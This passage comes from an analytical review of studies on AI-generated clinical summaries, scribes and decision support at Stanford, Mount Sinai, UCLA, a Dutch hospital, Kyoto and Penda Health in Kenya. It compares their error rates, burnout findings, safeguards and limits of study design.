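Stanford describes the summaries as safe, based on feedback from the physicians who used the tool. These physicians had the advantage of knowing the patients, but they could report only the errors they noticed, and clinicians in the paediatric emergency trial missed 20 of 44 known errors. The Stanford physicians also chose which drafts to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't. As a result, unused drafts received only 12% of the ratings, even though physicians left the draft unused in 43% of discharges. If they rejected some drafts because the drafts were bad, the ratings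 are too favourable.

Even if every rating was right, finding no severe cases in 100 drafts can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. The ratings also covered only potential harm, and the pilot didn't follow patients after discharge to see whether a summary had misled anyone.

The burnout result is weaker than it looks. Among the ten physicians who completed both surveys, the average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = 0.03). The pilot had no comparison group, so a quieter season or the research team's attention could have caused some of the drop. Physicians' ratings of their mental workload didn't change significantly. Of the seven with timing data from before the pilot, five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower. Savings that small seem unlikely to reduce exhaustion much, although starting from a draft may be less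 tiring than writing from scratch.

### Mount Sinai's much higher count

In a 2026 medRxiv preprint, Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated Epic's IP Insights in seven hospitals. This commercial tool summarises inpatients' notes inside the electronic health record. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), it wrote 706 summaries during 445 patient encounters and drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

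Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, and a good admission note may cover much of what 20 later notes contain. The tool therefore didn't necessarily miss 94% of the relevant information. The risk is that one of the unread notes holds the only mention of something important, such as the bleed in the apixaban example.

To count errors, the researchers built a detector that splits each summary into individual claims and checks them. They developed it on 30 summaries, then compared it with physicians' judgements on five more. The detector and the physicians agreed on 286 of the 295 claims in those five summaries (96.95%). The researchers then ran the detector on the other 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or an average of about seven of the 60 claims in each summary.

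Yesil Science calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which goes too far, because the detector can flag a claim wrongly. The nine disagreements in the validation amount to 3.1% of claims. If the other summaries followed the same pattern, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were errors that the detector missed.

The real uncertainty is larger, because those 295 claims came from only five patients' summaries. Claims in the same summary tend to share a source and a writing style, so they are not independent tests. One unusual case, such as a transplant with months of notes, could have changed the result considerably. Also, if 12% of claims are unsupported, a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 88% agreement.

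The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had regenerated its output. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical wording, and 37.9% had the same meaning. A summary has about 60 claims, and one added or missing detail may be enough to make a pair differ, so many of the differences could be trivial. But they create a problem for testing, because a hospital that checks one version of a summary may not have checked the version a doctor will read.

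97.8% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of distrust, but it could equally be a sign of too much trust, since the main safeguard is for clinicians to check the output.

### Why the two hospitals' results differ

Stanford's 2% is a share of summaries, while Mount Sinai's 11.79% is a share of claims. Converting both to errors per summary widens the gap. Stanford's physicians ticked error-type boxes 47 times across 100 drafts, or about 0.5 per draft, compared with seven flags per summary at Mount Sinai. A physician who found three inaccuracies in one draft may have ticked the box only once, but this is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference.

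The way people looked for errors probably matters more. At Stanford, a busy physician filled in a form about a draft, while at Mount Sinai, software checked every claim. These two methods could easily produce very different error counts from identical summaries, because in the census of AI scribes, changing only the reviewer's instructions raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%.

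The products also differ. MedAgentBrief reads the admission note and every progress note, then checks its own draft. A tool that reads only a small fraction of the notes is more likely to state something that a later note contradicts. An earlier Epic tool, which summarised notes for clinics and emergency departments, could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models accept far more text.

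Stanford's patients were also less severely ill than those on many hospital wards, so their stays may have been easier to summarise. Nobody has run the Mount Sinai detector on Stanford's drafts or asked Stanford's physicians to rate Epic's drafts, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the gap. Stanford's figures are best read as measuring how often physicians notice a problem. Mount Sinai's figures are closer to a full count of unsupported claims, but they come from a detector that has barely been tested, and they don't separate trivial claims from dangerous ones.

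### Are the drafts worse than what clinicians write?

Doctors' own summaries contain errors too, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare the tool's summaries with doctors'. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* made this comparison at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Epic's built-in tool, running on GPT-4o, produced summaries for 292 patients. Eight clinicians took part in the scoring without knowing whether a doctor or the software had written each summary.

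| Measure | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The total scores were equal, but the reviewers trusted fewer of the AI summaries. They rejected nine (3.1%) and only partly trusted another 34. Those 43 summaries matter more for patient safety than the equal totals, because a median doesn't show how bad the worst summaries are. Half of the AI summaries could have scored a perfect 5 for correctness even if a few were dangerous.

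This study tested the software's summaries without any editing by a doctor, so it shows how much work a reviewer would have left to do. About one summary in seven needed more than a quick read, and the reviewer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of AI consultation notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Because physicians' notes also contain hallucinations, switching to AI notes would raise a hospital's rate by less than the 31% figure alone suggests. But the comparison probably makes the AI notes look better than they are, because physicians' unsupported statements are more likely to be true.

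### Faster summaries in Kyoto, with errors in most drafts

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) is a small study of a system at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto. It recorded both the time saved and the errors in the drafts. A commercial AI service extracts facts from the record under nine fixed headings, such as past illnesses and swallowing, and a spreadsheet program copies the text into the hospital's template. For past and coexisting illnesses, the AI only proposes candidates, and the therapist selects the ones that apply. Therapists must check and correct everything else before finalising the summary.

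The median time per summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including time spent checking. The therapists timed themselves with stopwatches, on 16 summaries before the change and 22 after it. They knew what the study was for, so they may have worked faster than usual. Still, the 13-minute drop is large, and none of the nine therapists who wrote summaries in both periods became slower.

The two researchers, both physical therapists, also compared 11 of the AI drafts with the patients' records. Nine had at least one error. They counted 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and one omission. They used the error categories of Asgari and colleagues, in which hallucinations include statements that contradict the source as well as fabrications. Six of the 19 were fabrications, five of them major.

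This is the reverse of Stanford's pattern, in which omissions were common and hallucinations rare. The fixed headings may explain part of the difference. A form with a space for every topic makes it harder to leave one out, but it may also lead the model to fill a space that should stay empty. The evidence is thin, because the researchers rated only 11 drafts from a system they had helped to build. They also didn't count the errors left after therapists corrected the drafts, so a therapist who finished in ten minutes may have caught all ten major errors or only some of them.

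### A summary tool that clinicians rarely opened

UCLA tested another Epic tool, which summarises a patient's chart before an outpatient visit. The trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a 90-day study of 284 physicians, run before the health system offered the tool to everyone. Half received it and half worked as usual. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) gives the results from the preprint.

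The software wrote 74,474 summaries during the three-month trial in early 2026, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. That share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The roughly 142 clinicians with the tool interacted with an average of about 74 summaries each over the trial, or less than one a day.

Clinicians with the tool reported less burnout than those without it. They scored 27.4 points lower for task load on a 400-point scale and 0.24 points lower for work exhaustion on a four-point scale. They saved a negligible 1.2 seconds per charting encounter.

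The improvement in exhaustion scores is odd, because clinicians seldom used the tool and it saved them no time. Perhaps they opened the summaries only for their most daunting charts, where the help mattered most. Or they may have given better scores because they knew they had the new tool, which a trial like this can't hide from them. The second explanation would also cast doubt on Stanford's burnout result, which came from a before-and-after survey with no control group.

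More than half of users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. This isn't an error rate, because a user could raise a concern after one bad summary in three months, and a complaint about length would presumably count as a limitation. Yesil Science argues that clinicians would rather read the chart than trust a polished summary. That may be true of some, but a doctor who has known a patient for ten years has little need for even an accurate summary.

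Low use also limits what the trial can show about safety. Clinicians ignored six out of seven summaries and couldn't be misled by those, so the trial would find few harms even if the summaries were poor.

### Scribes in ordinary practice

The same health system ran a randomised trial of AI scribes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. From November 2024 to January 2025, it assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the rival scribe Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The primary outcome was time spent writing notes, and surveys measured burnout and workload. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* also reports that physicians' well-being may have improved.

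Neither measure shows whether the notes were accurate. A physician can save time because the draft is good or because they have stopped checking it. The researchers call for longer, multi-institution studies of how scribes affect the quality, cost and experience of care.

Family doctors interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* had to adjust nearly every summary the scribe produced. Almost all of them reported that it summarised the physical examination incorrectly, so they typed that part themselves. The errors may occur because doctors often examine a patient without saying aloud what they find. Several doctors also noticed missing risk factors, and one kept separate notes because the system wasn't reliable enough.

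The doctors found the drafts worse for phone calls, follow-up visits, consultations with several people in the room, and patients who switched between languages. Some thought the scribe was most useful in complex consultations, while others trusted it only for short, simple ones. An average error rate would hide these differences, so a clinic with many bilingual patients could get much worse drafts than a supplier's figures suggest.

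Most of the doctors still found it convenient to start from a draft. This is consistent with the census of commercial scribes, in which about two-thirds of notes had no verified error. A doctor can easily find a tool worthwhile at that rate, as long as they correct the errors that matter.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence about patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that reads what the officer enters into the record and automatically offers advice on diagnosis and treatment at key points in the visit. A red alert appears if the model flags something in the record as incorrect or harmful.

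*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports the first large study, which covered about 40,000 visits. It projected that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. All surveyed clinicians who had the tool thought it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, was a partner in the study and had an interest in a good result.

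A randomised trial followed in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release, with prompts that steered it towards Kenya's national guidelines. Experts then reviewed the cases and decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

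| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

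An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in the two groups, and 1 means no difference. In the first row, slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool, yet the ratio of 0.77 favours it because the ratio is adjusted for which clinic and which officer treated the patient. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for other reasons, the raw percentages are misleading.

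The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool might have a modest benefit or none.

### Why better notes didn't clearly help patients

The two Penda studies can both be right, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment isn't ideal. If the tool prevented a treatment error in 5% of visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have made the treatment fail, it would prevent 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range.

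The trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take about 46,000 patients in each group, roughly ten times as many as the trial had. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. Experts judged the diagnosis and treatment plan from what officers had written, and a tool that comments on the record encourages people to write fuller records. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run, but the $0.04 excludes the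 cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The officers also often disregarded the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

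Those figures give a minimum estimate of how often officers didn't fully follow good advice. They fully followed 195 alerts, and the panel rated 82 of all the alerts as neutral or worse. Even if the 716 decisions the panel considered unjustified included all of these, 439 would remain in which an officer didn't fully follow sound advice. Letting clinicians overrule the model protects patients from its bad advice, but here they overruled far more good advice than bad.

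The earlier Penda study reported that its results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The trial added no incentives so that it would test ordinary conditions. A hospital that wants the benefits may therefore need to put as much effort into getting clinicians to respond to alerts as into the model.

The safety results are reassuring but limited. Reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. But the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, whom bad advice could harm most. The panel also reviewed only cases with a red alert, so its ratings don't cover errors by officers that the model failed to flag. The researchers caution that the trial can't rule out rare harms.

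### How much did each safeguard contribute?

Most of these studies tested a complete package of model, software and human checking:

| Hospital and system | Design | Safeguards | How the study assessed errors | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, discharge summaries | Before and after, 384 discharges | Check for unsupported claims, source tags, physician's review | Users' reports on 100 drafts | None, only ratings of potential harm |
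| Mount Sinai, Epic inpatient summaries | Evaluation of 706 summaries | Clinician's own checking | Software flags on 671 summaries | None reported |
| Dutch hospital, Epic discharge summaries | Blinded comparison of 292 pairs | None, drafts left unedited | Clinicians' scores for correctness and trust | None reported |
| Kyoto, rehabilitation summaries | Before and after, 38 summaries | Fixed headings, therapist's review | Two therapists' check of 11 drafts | None reported |
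| UCLA, Epic chart summaries | Randomised, 284 clinicians | Clinician's own checking | Users' concerns | None reported |
| UCLA, two AI scribes | Randomised, 238 physicians | Physician's review | Not the primary outcome | Left to later studies |
| Penda, AI Consult | Randomised, 103 officers and 9,347 patients | Guideline-based prompts, officer makes the decision | Expert review of 1,000 red alerts | No significant difference in treatment failure |

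None of the seven switched a single safeguard on and off while keeping everything else the same. Stanford's low rate of hallucinations could be due to the final check, the note-by-note reading, the choice of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or physicians overlooking some errors, so a hospital that copied only the final check couldn't expect the same result. The randomised trials have the same limitation, because they compared a whole tool with no tool.

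Hospitals test this way because they want to know whether the product works as they would use it, and few would remove a safety check from half their patients' summaries for an experiment. They could test some safeguards without that risk by running two versions on the same records and showing doctors only the safer one.

Only the Kenyan trial measured patients' health outcomes, and it tested advice given during a visit. An error in a summary may cause harm much later and somewhere else. If the false sentence about apixaban led to a second bleed weeks after discharge, the hospital that produced the summary might never find out, because only another organisation might record the bleed.
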